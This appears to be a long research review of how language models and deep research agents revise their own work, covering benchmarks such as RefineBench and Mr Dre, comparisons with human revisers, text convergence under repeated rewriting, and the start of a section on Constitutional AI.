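The models usually stopped refining after three or four turns, even though most of their answers were still incomplete. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became about 70 per cent shorter after its first answer. In a probability problem about throwing balls into boxes, it tried several approaches on the first turn. By the third turn, it was mainly checking that its solution was consistent, and concluded that no substantive changes were needed. Sommers's students also stopped once a draft passed the checks they knew how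 to make.

The self-refinement prompt may have contributed to these results. It contains no instruction to reread the question, criticise the answer or list what a good answer should contain, whereas Self-Refine used worked examples of useful criticism for each task. RefineBench therefore tests what a model does when a user simply asks it to improve an answer, and a more demanding prompt might produce better revisions.

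### Finding faults and fixing them

The full-checklist condition was meant to show whether models fail to find faults or fail to fix them. Lee and colleagues report it for two models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after four revisions:

| Help | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 4.6 |
| Full checklist | 75.8 | 48.2 |
| Only the items the answer failed | 94.7 | 69.7 |

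The checklist raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 44.5 points and Llama's by 43.6. Both models could evidently write much of what their answers lacked, but hadn't added it when asked to refine the answers without help. Telling them which items they had failed added another 19 points for Gemini and 21 for Llama. Even with the checklist, the models sometimes failed to detect that an answer didn't meet it, or stopped revising too early.

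Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can refine but have trouble identifying what to fix. That is probably right, but the checklist can also supply knowledge that a model lacks. A law student who has never heard of a court reducing the price wouldn't notice that it was missing from an answer, but the checklist would tell the student that the remedy exists. As *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a model's own criticism can't identify information that the model doesn't have. The test therefore measures two weaknesses together, overlooking a known point and not knowing it. Llama's large gain suggests that overlooking was common, since the checklist usually names a topic and leaves the model to explain it.

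Research on reasoning also suggests that finding mistakes is harder than correcting them. Zhang describes finding mistakes as a bottleneck, citing Tyen and colleagues (2024), who tested it separately from correcting mistakes whose location was known.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow an obvious error, such as a contradiction or a failed check, from those that begin with doubt about a step that looks fine. Ordinary models rarely made the second kind of correction, but reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, made it consistently. This matters for essays because an omission usually causes no contradiction. For example, Belle's lawyer could leave out the price reduction and everything else in the answer would still be correct.

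RefineBench gives limited support to the idea that reasoning models are better at self-refinement. The reasoning version of one Qwen model gained 1.4 points, while the ordinary version lost 1.6. This difference is tiny compared with the effect of a checklist.

### How much of the gain is built in

In guided refinement, the feedback comes from the same checklist that GPT-4.1 uses for grading. A model that follows the feedback will almost automatically score higher, so the rise to 98.4 doesn't measure how much the answers improved by any other standard.

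How much of the answer the feedback reveals depends on the problem. One biology question requires picking the three of eight sets of examples that correctly illustrate a kind of mimicry or warning signal. A checklist item for that question lists the correct sets as 1, 4 and 8, so a model that receives it as feedback only has to copy the numbers. In the bar exam question, the feedback names the legal point to include but doesn't supply the finished paragraph.

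Other items reveal much less. In one mathematics problem, the model must find the probability that a marble jumping between bins escapes before it melts. The checklist covers whether the response has set up and solved the right equations, but doesn't give the answer of 3/10. For a question about who played white in a famous chess game, the feedback reveals little more than that the model named the wrong player. Lee and colleagues don't separate the results by how much the feedback reveals, so their results don't show how much of the gain required real problem-solving.

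Guided models can also benefit from the grader's mistakes. The grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with human experts on 90 per cent of verdicts on individual items. If it overlooks a point that the answer already makes, a guided model will get feedback to include that point and can then state it more prominently, but a model refining on its own will not get this feedback.

In the partly guided condition, where feedback covered half of the checklist, the models dealt accurately with those items but still struggled with the rest. This is evidence against explaining the guided results by saying that criticism of any kind makes a model reread its answer more carefully. If it did, the other items should have improved substantially too.

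The students Sommers studied similarly avoided changing anything their teachers hadn't marked. A model may also treat a list of corrections as the whole task, since the guided prompt asks it only to consider the feedback. But the results were also poor with the self-refinement prompt, which has no such limit, so a narrow reading of the instructions can't fully explain them.

This built-in advantage makes guided refinement a poor estimate of what a typical user's comments would achieve. Few users can name every missing point in a legal answer, and those who can may not need the model's help. But the results show that large models can carry out specific requests for changes, usually within one or two revisions.

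### Where unaided revision works

Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.8 points from self-refinement on RefineBench, but it gained 13.4 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. The contest has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to only four of them. Still, competition problems suit self-refinement because each has a single numerical answer, which a model can often check by substituting it back or solving the problem another way. The model gained 0.6 points on an easier set of maths problems, where it already got nearly everything right.

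Revision doesn't help much with every kind of mathematics problem, however. Nearly half of RefineBench's problems are in mathematics and statistics, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little on them. These problems often require a proof or a full explanation, and the answer has to satisfy every item on the checklist.

Both models did better in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points (about 11 of the 142 problems) and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0 (about 7). Law accounts for about half of Claude's total gain. This may be because bar exam answers follow a standard pattern, in which a lawyer considers each possible remedy, its requirements and the defences against it. A model that knows the pattern can use it as its own checklist. Adding a missing defence is also unlikely to damage the rest of the answer. But GPT-5 refined poorly in law and well in mathematics, so the subject alone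 doesn't determine whether a model can improve its work.

Stav and colleagues tested directly whether self-correction works better when answers are easy to check. One of their tasks was to make a logical formula true by choosing a value for each variable. Here is a small invented example:

> (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

If all three variables are true, the last bracket fails, because it needs either B or C to be false. Changing B to false makes the whole formula true. Finding values that work can be very hard in a long formula, but checking a proposed set only requires reading each bracket in turn.

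On this task, self-correction removed an average of 66 per cent of the errors that five models had made. It made correct answers wrong on at most 2.1 per cent of all the problems for any model, compared with up to 13 per cent on the harder general reasoning and knowledge questions. Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easily answers could be checked in the different parts of a reasoning test. Models tended to gain more where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65) and where questions required more reasoning (0.54). Gains were close to zero or negative on tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films.

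When a model has nothing to check against, it may make changes for their own sake. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved. Essays are more like clues than formulas, because no simple procedure can confirm that an argument is complete or that a new paragraph is better than the old one.

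### Have newer models closed the gap?

All the models in RefineBench date from 2025 or earlier, and the version Lee and colleagues published at a 2026 conference reports the same scores. Those results can't show how well current models refine long answers.

Stav and colleagues tested newer models on shorter tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model released in 2026, improved without outside help on every test they ran, although the gain in one word game was too small to rule out chance. Its score on the logical formulas rose from 61 to 83 per cent. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, it rose from 16.5 to 23.5 per cent. The larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 97 to 100 per cent on the formulas. It is no longer fair to say that models in general cannot self-correct, and it may never have been.

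The stronger of these models didn't correct a larger share of its mistakes, though. On the reasoning questions without answer options, Gemini 3 Pro Preview corrected about 9 per cent of its wrong answers and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite about 24 per cent. On the multiple-choice questions, where a second guess can be right by chance, both corrected about a quarter. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a similar finding by Li (2026), that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate because stronger models' remaining errors are deeper. A strong model has avoided the easy mistakes, and may have caught others while reasoning before its first answer.

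Stav and colleagues included neither long-form writing nor a guided condition, so their results don't show whether the gap has narrowed for essays. A later model could also score closer to its guided result because it left less out of its first answer. To show that models had become better at revising, researchers would need to give old and new models the same flawed drafts and compare how many faults each found.

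## Whether a second look adds anything: people and models compared

RefineBench tested only models, so it can't show whether people would do any better without being told what was wrong. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same questions, then showed them an earlier answer with a short explanation and let them keep or change it.

Tao and colleagues used three tasks. In the first (908 items), participants read a film review and estimated its rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers compared with the actual rating. In the second (709 items), participants saw an answer to a maths problem, possibly a wrong one, and chose which of four explanations had led to it. In the third (250 items), they answered questions about the order and timing of events in a passage.

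In self-revision, participants revised their own earlier answers. In peer revision, people revised other people's answers and models revised models' answers. In the cross-agent condition, people revised models' answers and models revised people's.

The instructions always described the earlier answer as "another annotator's" and asked the reviser to agree or disagree, even in self-revision. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models correct an error more readily when it seems to come from an outside source than when it is in their own output. The models may therefore have changed their answers more readily than they would in an ordinary critique-and-revise loop.

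### Who improved

The human participants were crowd workers in India, about ten to fifteen for each task. These are the averages before and after revision:

| Reviser | Film ratings (squared error, lower is better) | Maths explanations (% right) | Order of events (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
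| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |

People improved on their first scores by 17.8 per cent on the film ratings, 6.0 per cent on the maths and 4.7 per cent on the order of events. Every model got worse at rating films, so none improved on all three tasks. People also changed their answers less often than the models did, and a larger share of their changes were improvements.

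The differences in the film figures look larger than they are because the errors are squared. A typical human rating was off by about 1.6 points at first and 1.4 after revision, while Claude's went from about 1.3 to 1.4. Even after revising, people's ratings were less accurate on average than the first ratings of four of the five models. People had more room to improve, although that doesn't explain why the models got worse.

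The instructions explain part of the models' decline. When Tao and colleagues told the models to change a rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and the decline shrank but didn't disappear.

Most of these models date from 2024. In an appendix, Tao and colleagues report results for two newer ones on the maths task, each run five times. Neither improved. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8 to 96.4 per cent, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5.2 fell slightly, from 84.2 to 83.1.

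Tao and colleagues also compared revising with answering again from scratch, ten times for each model and task. They state that revising was never significantly better, but their table has one exception. On the event-ordering task, Claude scored 54.8 per cent when it revised and 53.0 when it answered from scratch.

### Finding the mistake and fixing it

On the maths task, the models showed some ability to detect their mistakes. They were about 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. With film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6, so they could hardly distinguish their better ratings from their worse ones.

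To test correction separately, Tao and colleagues told the models whether each maths answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct answer. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would correct a third of its mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41 per cent and Claude 37 per cent. GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Mistral and Llama corrected only 17 per cent, so they must often have repeated the rejected answer or favoured another wrong one.

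Models did much better on RefineBench with guided feedback, but that feedback named the missing points, whereas "your answer is wrong" doesn't identify the error. Most of the benefit for the weaker models came from learning which answers to leave unchanged.

### Did people really have no new information?

It is unclear how much of the human gain comes from self-revision, because the second-round answers that Tao and colleagues describe also include peer revision. Someone who sees another person's answer has new information. On the maths task, individuals were right 83.0 per cent of the time at first, but the majority answer was right 90.3 per cent of the time, so people were making different mistakes. A participant could have gained from a peer's answer without noticing anything wrong with their own.

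Examinations provide a cleaner test, since candidates can reconsider their answers but can't see anyone else's. *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* (Ouyang, Harik and colleagues, 2019) analysed the answers of 27,830 people taking an American medical licensing examination. In an hour-long block of 40 to 45 questions, the average candidate went back to 16 and changed 1.4 answers. Of these 1.4 changes, 0.59 were from wrong to right and 0.40 from right to wrong, and most of the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

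A second look therefore helped, but added only about a fifth of a question per block. The candidates chose what to reconsider, and a later question may sometimes have reminded them of something useful. Tao and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had to respond to an earlier answer on every item they revised.

People can also do worse on a second attempt, especially when they have to change their answer. Vul and Pashler had participants estimate quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then required them to give a second, different estimate. The average squared error rose from 555 to 638. But the average of each person's two estimates had an error of 508, so the second guess was useful even though it was worse than the first. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment and confirmed the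 benefit of averaging.

### Measuring the gain in bits

Tao and colleagues also express the change in accuracy in bits, the unit of information theory. For questions with a fixed set of answers, the formula comes down to this:

```
gain in bits = log2(share right after revision)
             − log2(share right before revision)
```

Suppose a model answers one maths question ten times and is right five times. Its remaining uncertainty is −log2(0.5), or 1 bit. If it is right eight times out of ten after revising, the uncertainty falls to 0.32 bits, a gain of 0.68. If it is right only four times, the uncertainty rises to 1.32 bits, a loss of 0.32. For the film ratings, a similar formula that compares squared errors gives a gain of 0.14 bits for people and a loss of 0.18 for Claude.

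The bits put the maths and film results on a common scale, but Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the bits aren't independent evidence, because they only restate the accuracy and error figures. The bits also don't measure mutual information, which is the quantity in the paper's formal definition and can never be negative. A loss in bits means that the answers got worse, but it doesn't show why.

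### Can thinking again reduce uncertainty?

Tao and colleagues argue that a second pass without outside information can't reduce a model's uncertainty about the right answer. The model produced its first answer from the question, so that answer can't contain any information about the right one that wasn't already in the question or the model.

This resembles a theorem called the data processing inequality, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) states in a discussion of apparent paradoxes about information. Anything computed from data about an unknown quantity can't contain more information about that quantity than the data does. Rewriting a witness statement, for example, can't add evidence about the crime.

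The theorem is correct, but it leaves out the effort needed to use the information. The question "What is 37 × 43?" already determines the answer, 1,591. In the theorem's sense, someone who has read the question has no uncertainty left for the multiplication to remove. But anyone who can't do it instantly will still learn something from working it out. If the argument ruled out gains from a second look, it would also rule out gains from spending longer on the first.

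In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed a measure of information that depends on what an observer can compute. By this measure, computation can create usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* also attributes the paradox to the assumption of unlimited computing power.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that was trained to find flaws in its own proofs and then refined each proof up to seven times. On average, its proofs for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist improved substantially. Some of this gain probably came from having more room, since a difficult proof often didn't fit into one attempt. An automatic checker scored those proofs. Human experts graded the results of a larger search, in which the model refined many proofs in parallel and solved five of the six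 problems from the 2025 Olympiad.

The argument is more convincing for film ratings. Thinking longer can't establish whether someone who wrote a favourable review gave the film 7 or 8. But the models' first ratings were mostly closer to the real ones than people's were, so the reviews contained clues that people hadn't fully used and could pick up on a second reading. The argument also can't explain why the models' answers got worse, because a limit on improvement doesn't cause a decline. Like the translations in the earlier study, the models' answers may have moved towards what each model would normally produce.

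Even when extra computation helps, revision may not be the best use of it. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, compared two ways for a small maths model to use the same amount of computation. The model either produced many independent answers, or revised each answer until it stopped changing and then started a new one. Both methods took the most common final answer. They were about equally accurate on three of five sets of maths problems, and independent answers did better on the other two, by up to 7.3 percentage points. This alternative to revision is less useful for long texts, however, because there is no obvious way to take a majority vote among essays.

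### When the text stops changing

Tao and colleagues tried up to five passes on the maths task and found that any gain came almost entirely in the first. To see whether prose settles into a stable version, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine learning papers ten times each. In each round, the model saw only the paper's title and the latest version of the abstract.

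Wu and colleagues measured each round's changes by edit distance, the number of characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the next, as a share of the text. At the model's usual settings, the average closely followed this curve, where t is 0 for the first revision:

```
share changed = 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070
```

On the curve, changes fall from about 6.6 per cent in the first revision to about 3.0, 1.6 and 1.1 per cent in the next three. They level off at 0.7 per cent, so the model keeps making small changes.

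The researchers counted an abstract as settled once two revisions in a row each changed less than 2 per cent of its characters and altered its word count by less than 3 per cent. All 50 abstracts settled, after an average of 2.4 rounds. When they set the model to choose the most likely wording every time, the average fell to 1.4. Changes after that point were mostly to punctuation, hyphens and minor phrasing.

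At the usual settings, 94 per cent of the abstracts came back unchanged from at least one round, but only 56 per cent were unchanged in the last round. Some must therefore have started changing again, so one unchanged version doesn't prove that the model has finished.

The prompt made the abstracts more likely to settle because it included instructions for GPT-5.5 to keep sentences that were already optimal and avoid unnecessary synonyms. The abstracts also came from published papers, so they had presumably been revised already, which left less to fix.

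With other instructions, a text can keep changing. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had older models paraphrase texts for 15 rounds, and the wording tended to alternate between two similar versions. The same happened when they asked the models to polish the texts. In one example from *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), a small model kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When Geng and colleagues allowed some randomness in word choice, whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly in 50 rounds. A loop that stops only when nothing changes could therefore run indefinitely without improving the text.

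### Whether a settled text is a better one

Wu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judge ten of the abstracts, and it preferred the tenth revision every time. These are its average scores out of 5:

| Quality | Original | First revision | Tenth revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Scientific style | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Technical fidelity | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

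The abstracts may well have become easier to read, but perfect scores from one model on ten texts are weak evidence. The rise after the first revision is surprisingly large, given that most of the editing was done by then. Wu and colleagues don't report hiding the order of the versions from the judge, so it may have favoured the version it took to be the latest. No human expert checked whether the revisions had preserved the technical claims.

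*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) gives another reason for caution. After a refinement loop, a model judge rated 176 of 183 clinical notes as more complete, but the wording of 165 had moved further from the reference notes they were supposed to imitate. The judge rated notes higher for including every fact from the consultation, while the reference notes were more selective.

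Bilal and colleagues make the general point about maths answers, where it is easier to check. Once revision reproduces an answer exactly, revising it again with the same model, prompt and settings is pointless, but the answer may still be wrong.

Sommers's students stopped for a similar reason, once their essays broke none of the rules they knew. An abstract whose conclusion doesn't follow from its results could likewise stop changing as quickly as a sound one, especially under a prompt that forbids changes to its claims. But the students could name their rules, and some told Sommers that something larger was still wrong. An edit distance close to zero doesn't show whether such a problem remains.

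A text that has stopped changing under one prompt may change again under another. Wu and colleagues used the same prompt in all ten rounds. Asking GPT-5.5 whether each abstract's conclusion followed from its results might have started the changes again, but they didn't test this.

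## Research reports that lose content when they are revised

The abstracts that GPT-5.5 revised were only a paragraph long. A reviser can lose much more content from a long report with dozens of sources. Deep research agents produce such reports by having one or more language models search the web, read what they find and write a long answer with citations. A user who asks an agent to add one point probably expects the rest of the report to stay the same.

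Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five agents in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, using a suite called Mr Dre. Two were commercial products, OpenAI's agent and Perplexity's Sonar. The others were LangChain's Open Deep Research, running mainly on GPT-4.1-mini, and two agents with downloadable models, Tongyi and DR Tulu. The agents answered 266 questions from three collections. Experts had already listed the points a good report on each question should contain, and the average ranged from 13 to 26 points per question across the collections.

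Each agent then revised its report after one of three kinds of feedback. Content feedback asked for one point that the report had missed or covered only partly. Format feedback asked for something like a glossary or more subheadings, which shouldn't affect the content. The third kind, self-reflection, consisted only of the prompt "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

### Counting what a revision breaks

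A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave each point on the experts' list a score of 1 if the report covered it, 0.5 if it covered it partly and 0 if it didn't. Coverage is the average of these scores, with more weight on important points. The incorporation rate is the share of requests that the agent carried out. The break rate measures the damage:

```
break rate = points whose score fell
             ÷ points the draft covered fully or partly
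```

Suppose experts list ten equally important points for a report on opening the town library on Sundays. The draft covers five fully, two partly and three not at all, so its coverage is 60 per cent. The user asks for one of the missing points, the cost of heating. The new version includes it, but no longer explains where the money would come from and covers staffing only partly.

The agent made every change the user asked for, so the incorporation rate is 100 per cent. But two of the seven points that the draft covered have got worse, which makes the break rate 29 per cent. Coverage has fallen to 55 per cent.

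Chen and colleagues also measured citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims that the cited pages support. They based a separate presentation score on ten yes-or-no questions about structure, headings, lists and wording.

### One point added, several lost

The agents carried out over 90 per cent of the requests in every case but one, and damaged other content as they did so. All figures are percentages:

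| Agent | Content requests carried out | Break rate, content | Format requests carried out | Break rate, format | Break rate, self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 93.6 | 29.7 | 98.5 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Sonar | 92.6 | 34.3 | 85.5 | 27.8 | 20.5 |
| LangChain | 93.0 | 38.6 | 91.1 | 23.9 | 8.5 |
| Tongyi | 90.2 | 31.5 | 94.3 | 23.2 | 9.9 |
| DR Tulu | 90.3 | 23.5 | 94.9 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

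Averaged over the three kinds of feedback, each agent broke between 16 and 28 per cent of the points it had covered. After content feedback, coverage fell for every agent except DR Tulu, by up to 11.5 points, although the feedback had identified something missing. On a list of 26 points, one addition raises coverage by about four percentage points at most, which doesn't make up for damage to several others. Citation faithfulness also fell, by 4 to 27 points, for all four agents that cite sources. (Tongyi's developers didn't train it to.)

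The format results are more surprising, because these requests gave the agents no reason to remove anything. One user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the data-analysis company Palantir. The agent wrote shorter sentences, but it also reduced a passage on Palantir going public to a brief mention and dropped the point that early revenue had come mainly from government contracts.

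Chen and colleagues continued giving content feedback on 75 of the questions through three revisions. Three agents gradually improved their coverage, while Tongyi and Sonar made little progress or lost coverage. By the third revision, all five were 9 to 26 points below the coverage they would have reached by carrying out every request without breaking anything. The agents also undid their own repairs. Sonar's latest version satisfied only 66 per cent of all the requests it had received, although the earlier requests were still in its prompt.

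Asking for several points at once raised coverage more and lowered the break rate. Part of the drop in the break rate may be automatic, because a requested point that the draft half-covered counts towards that rate and will usually improve. Even so, a user with five requests would do better to send them together than one at a time.

### Whether self-reflection polished the reports

If models tend to polish the surface and neglect the substance, it should be easiest to see when nobody tells them what to fix. These are the changes after self-reflection, in points, averaged over the three collections of questions:

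| Agent | Coverage | Citation faithfulness | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −2.1 | −6.6 | +1.5 |
| Sonar | −5.9 | −61.3 | +4.4 |
| LangChain | +3.6 | −5.5 | −0.1 |
| Tongyi | −0.3 | – | −0.3 |
| DR Tulu | −0.5 | −4.1 | −1.4 |

After revision, 68 per cent of Sonar's reports had no citations. Their presentation improved in all three collections while citation faithfulness fell by 56 to 67 points, which seems to be a case of polish. If the reports without citations scored zero for faithfulness, they would account for about five-sixths of the fall. Failing to show where claims came from is a serious fault in a research report, but it doesn't mean that the claims had become false.

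Dropping the citations may even have helped its presentation score. One of the ten questions is whether cross-references, including in-text citations, are consistent, and the scoring omits that question for a report that has none. The gain was small, less than one extra question passed for every two reports.

OpenAI's agent showed a milder version of the same pattern, and the other three didn't show it. LangChain's agent did nearly the opposite, covering more of the experts' points and making about eleven more claims per report, but its sources supported fewer than two of the additional claims. The presentation scores of these three agents started at 97 or higher, so they had almost no room to rise.

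The presentation questions also cover whether sections follow a logical order, which is a matter of global revision, so a higher score doesn't show that an agent made only surface changes. These results are good evidence that self-reflection can damage sound material, but only weak evidence that polishing causes the damage.

### Why an instruction to leave the rest alone isn't enough

Like the model in Self-Refine, all five agents respond to feedback by writing out the whole text again. They may summarise or leave out a paragraph that should have stayed, or replace it with something from a new search. An agent that searches again may also find different sources, and then has to match old claims to new citations.

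Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's feedback into a list of edits, each tied to a quotation from the report, with orders to change nothing else. In the second, a separate model with a search tool did the revising. After content feedback, these were the results:

| | OpenAI: break rate (%) | OpenAI: change in citation faithfulness | DR Tulu: break rate (%) | DR Tulu: change in citation faithfulness |
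|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.6 | −22.2 | 25.6 | −4.1 |
| List of edits | 16.1 | −26.3 | 14.1 | +1.3 |
| Separate reviser | 10.7 | −30.4 | 9.5 | −8.4 |

The separate reviser cut the break rate by nearly two-thirds, and coverage now rose by more than five points for both agents. But revision damaged citations more than before, and neither remedy helped much with format requests. Under both remedies, the model was told to edit locally but still had to return the complete report, so it had no way to leave text untouched.

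Tools that edit a file directly may not prevent this loss. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging them again. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted an average of 25 per cent of the content. The researchers also tested four OpenAI models with tools for writing files and running code, and the models did slightly worse with the tools than without them. However, GPT-5.4 still wrote the files out itself about half the time, so this was not a full test of local editing.

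Most of the loss came from occasional large failures rather than gradual loss. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest ones mainly corrupted what they kept, which a user is less likely to notice. Models are quickly getting better at preserving content. GPT-4o preserved 15 per cent of it, and GPT-5.4, released about 16 months later, preserved 72 per cent.

### How much of the break rate is the judge's doing

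The break rate counts only falls in score, so it rises when the judge wrongly marks a point down, and wrongly marking a point up doesn't offset this. Even a report whose content hadn't changed could have a positive break rate. Chen and colleagues report break rates significantly above zero, but an unreliable judge alone could produce that result.

Two of the researchers also checked by hand the judge's verdicts on 30 points that it had counted as broken. They agreed with 95 per cent of the verdicts on the drafts and 97 per cent of those on the revisions. If the judge never got both verdicts wrong on the same point, about one break in twelve would be false. The sample is small, though, and the reviewers knew what the judge had decided, which may have made them more likely to agree.

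Other research gives more reason for doubt. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which supplied some of the questions, measured how well model judges agreed with people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.53 to 0.57 with three grades, as in Mr Dre, and 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades. *DRBench Pro* (2026) also found better agreement with two. In Mr Dre, a drop from "covered" to "partly covered" is enough to count as a break.

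Random variation in the judge's verdicts is probably small. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a model graded the same 30 answers about code five times and gave almost identical verdicts. The greater risk is that a judge marks a point down because the agent has reworded it. Chen and colleagues could have measured this by grading paraphrased reports with unchanged content, but they didn't.

Their results limit how much of the measured damage could be judge error. Random errors would have raised about as many scores as they lowered and left average coverage unchanged, but average coverage fell. The same judge recorded a break rate of 8.5 per cent for LangChain's agent after self-reflection and 38.6 per cent after content feedback. Even if all of the first figure were error, 30 points of the second would remain, unless heavier rewording misled the judge more often. Most of the damage after content feedback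 is therefore probably real. The break rate of about 10 per cent that remained with the separate reviser might be largely error.

Laban and colleagues' results support this view, because they compared documents with purpose-built programs instead of a model judge and still found heavy losses.

### Feedback on the research instead of the report

A request to add one missing point doesn't include the reason the agent missed it. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested feedback on how the agent had done its research. A model looked for patterns in what a report had covered and missed, then described two or three weaknesses without giving away the answers. Its feedback on a financial report included advice to use quarterly filings instead of annual summaries.

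They ran LangChain's agent with three models on 50 research tasks. A newer model, GPT-5.2, judged each criterion as met or unmet, with no partial credit, so a criterion counted as broken only if it went from met to unmet.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the draft | 37.8 | 44.8 | 57.2 |
| After self-reflection | 40.2 | 44.9 | 56.7 |
| After one revision with research feedback | 53.1 | 56.2 | 65.4 |
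| After a second | 54.5 | 51.2 | 69.4 |
| Satisfied criteria lost in the second (%) | 18.6 | 23.6 | 9.0 |
| Citations kept in the second (%) | 37.2 | 27.0 | 54.0 |
| Five-word sequences kept in the second (%) | 6.6 | 1.8 | 26.7 |

Self-reflection again produced almost no net gain. With DeepSeek, the agent met 199 new criteria but stopped meeting 198 that it had met before. Presentation scores fell for all three models, while breadth and depth of analysis improved.

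The first revision with research feedback raised scores by 8 to 15 points. The agents still lost 13 to 17 per cent of the criteria they had met, about as many as after self-reflection, but they gained far more. In Mr Dre, nearly the same system as the GPT-4.1-mini version lost coverage when asked for a single point, though the questions and the judge were different. Broad feedback didn't make the agents better at keeping what they had, but it probably helped because it led to improvements on many criteria at once.

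In the second revision, GPT-4.1 gained 219 criteria and lost 281, partly because it had fewer left to gain and more to lose. Reports that got worse had averaged 66 beforehand, while those that improved had averaged 45, although chance alone would produce some of that difference.

DeepSeek kept much more of its previous text and lost the least content. This is consistent with rewriting causing the losses, but three models are too few to establish it. DeepSeek's reports were also about four times as long as the others, so it had more room to add new material without cutting the old.

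Every model had been prompted to keep whatever was still valid. In the financial report, the agent found one of the quarterly figures it needed but reported that another was unavailable. It also replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and left a $500 million debt off its list.

### When a change should affect the whole

Sommers wrote that for experienced writers "each addition or deletion is a reordering of the whole". If someone revises the library report to mention that evening opening ended in 2019, they have to reconsider what the Saturday figures show, and may have to drop a claim based on them. So an agent that changes more than the user asked isn't necessarily wrong, but the break rate would count even a sensible cut as damage.

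However, sensible cuts can explain only a little of the damage. A request for a glossary is no reason to cut an argument, and the points on the experts' lists belong in a good report whatever else it contains. The adults in Sommers's study added and removed details according to what they felt the essay needed, whereas GPT-4.1 kept fewer than one in fifty of the five-word sequences in its draft, which is closer to writing another report on the same question.

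A system that edited only the relevant passages would protect the rest, but it could leave the claim about Saturdays next to the fact that undermines it. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) compares local repair with complete rewriting for summaries that new information has made out of date. Local repair worked best for replacing particular facts, such as a number. Complete rewriting was better overall, because the new information often changed the account of the whole event. A research agent needs to be able to do both and to judge which a request calls for. The agents in Mr Dre wrote a new report whether the user wanted a missing argument added or a few more subheadings.

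## When one model criticises, revises and grades

Developers also use critique-and-revise loops to write training data. A bad habit in that data can do more harm than lost content in one user's research report, because the habit can turn up in everything the next model writes.

The best-known early method of this kind is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022). The researchers wanted to make a chatbot harmless without having people label harmful answers, which usually took tens of thousands of labels. They replaced the labels with sixteen short principles, the core of what they called a constitution.

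### From a harmful answer to a training example

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, so it often went along with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a made-up app called VeryEasyHack. A prewritten instruction then tells the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model's critique is that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Another instruction tells it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against hacking.

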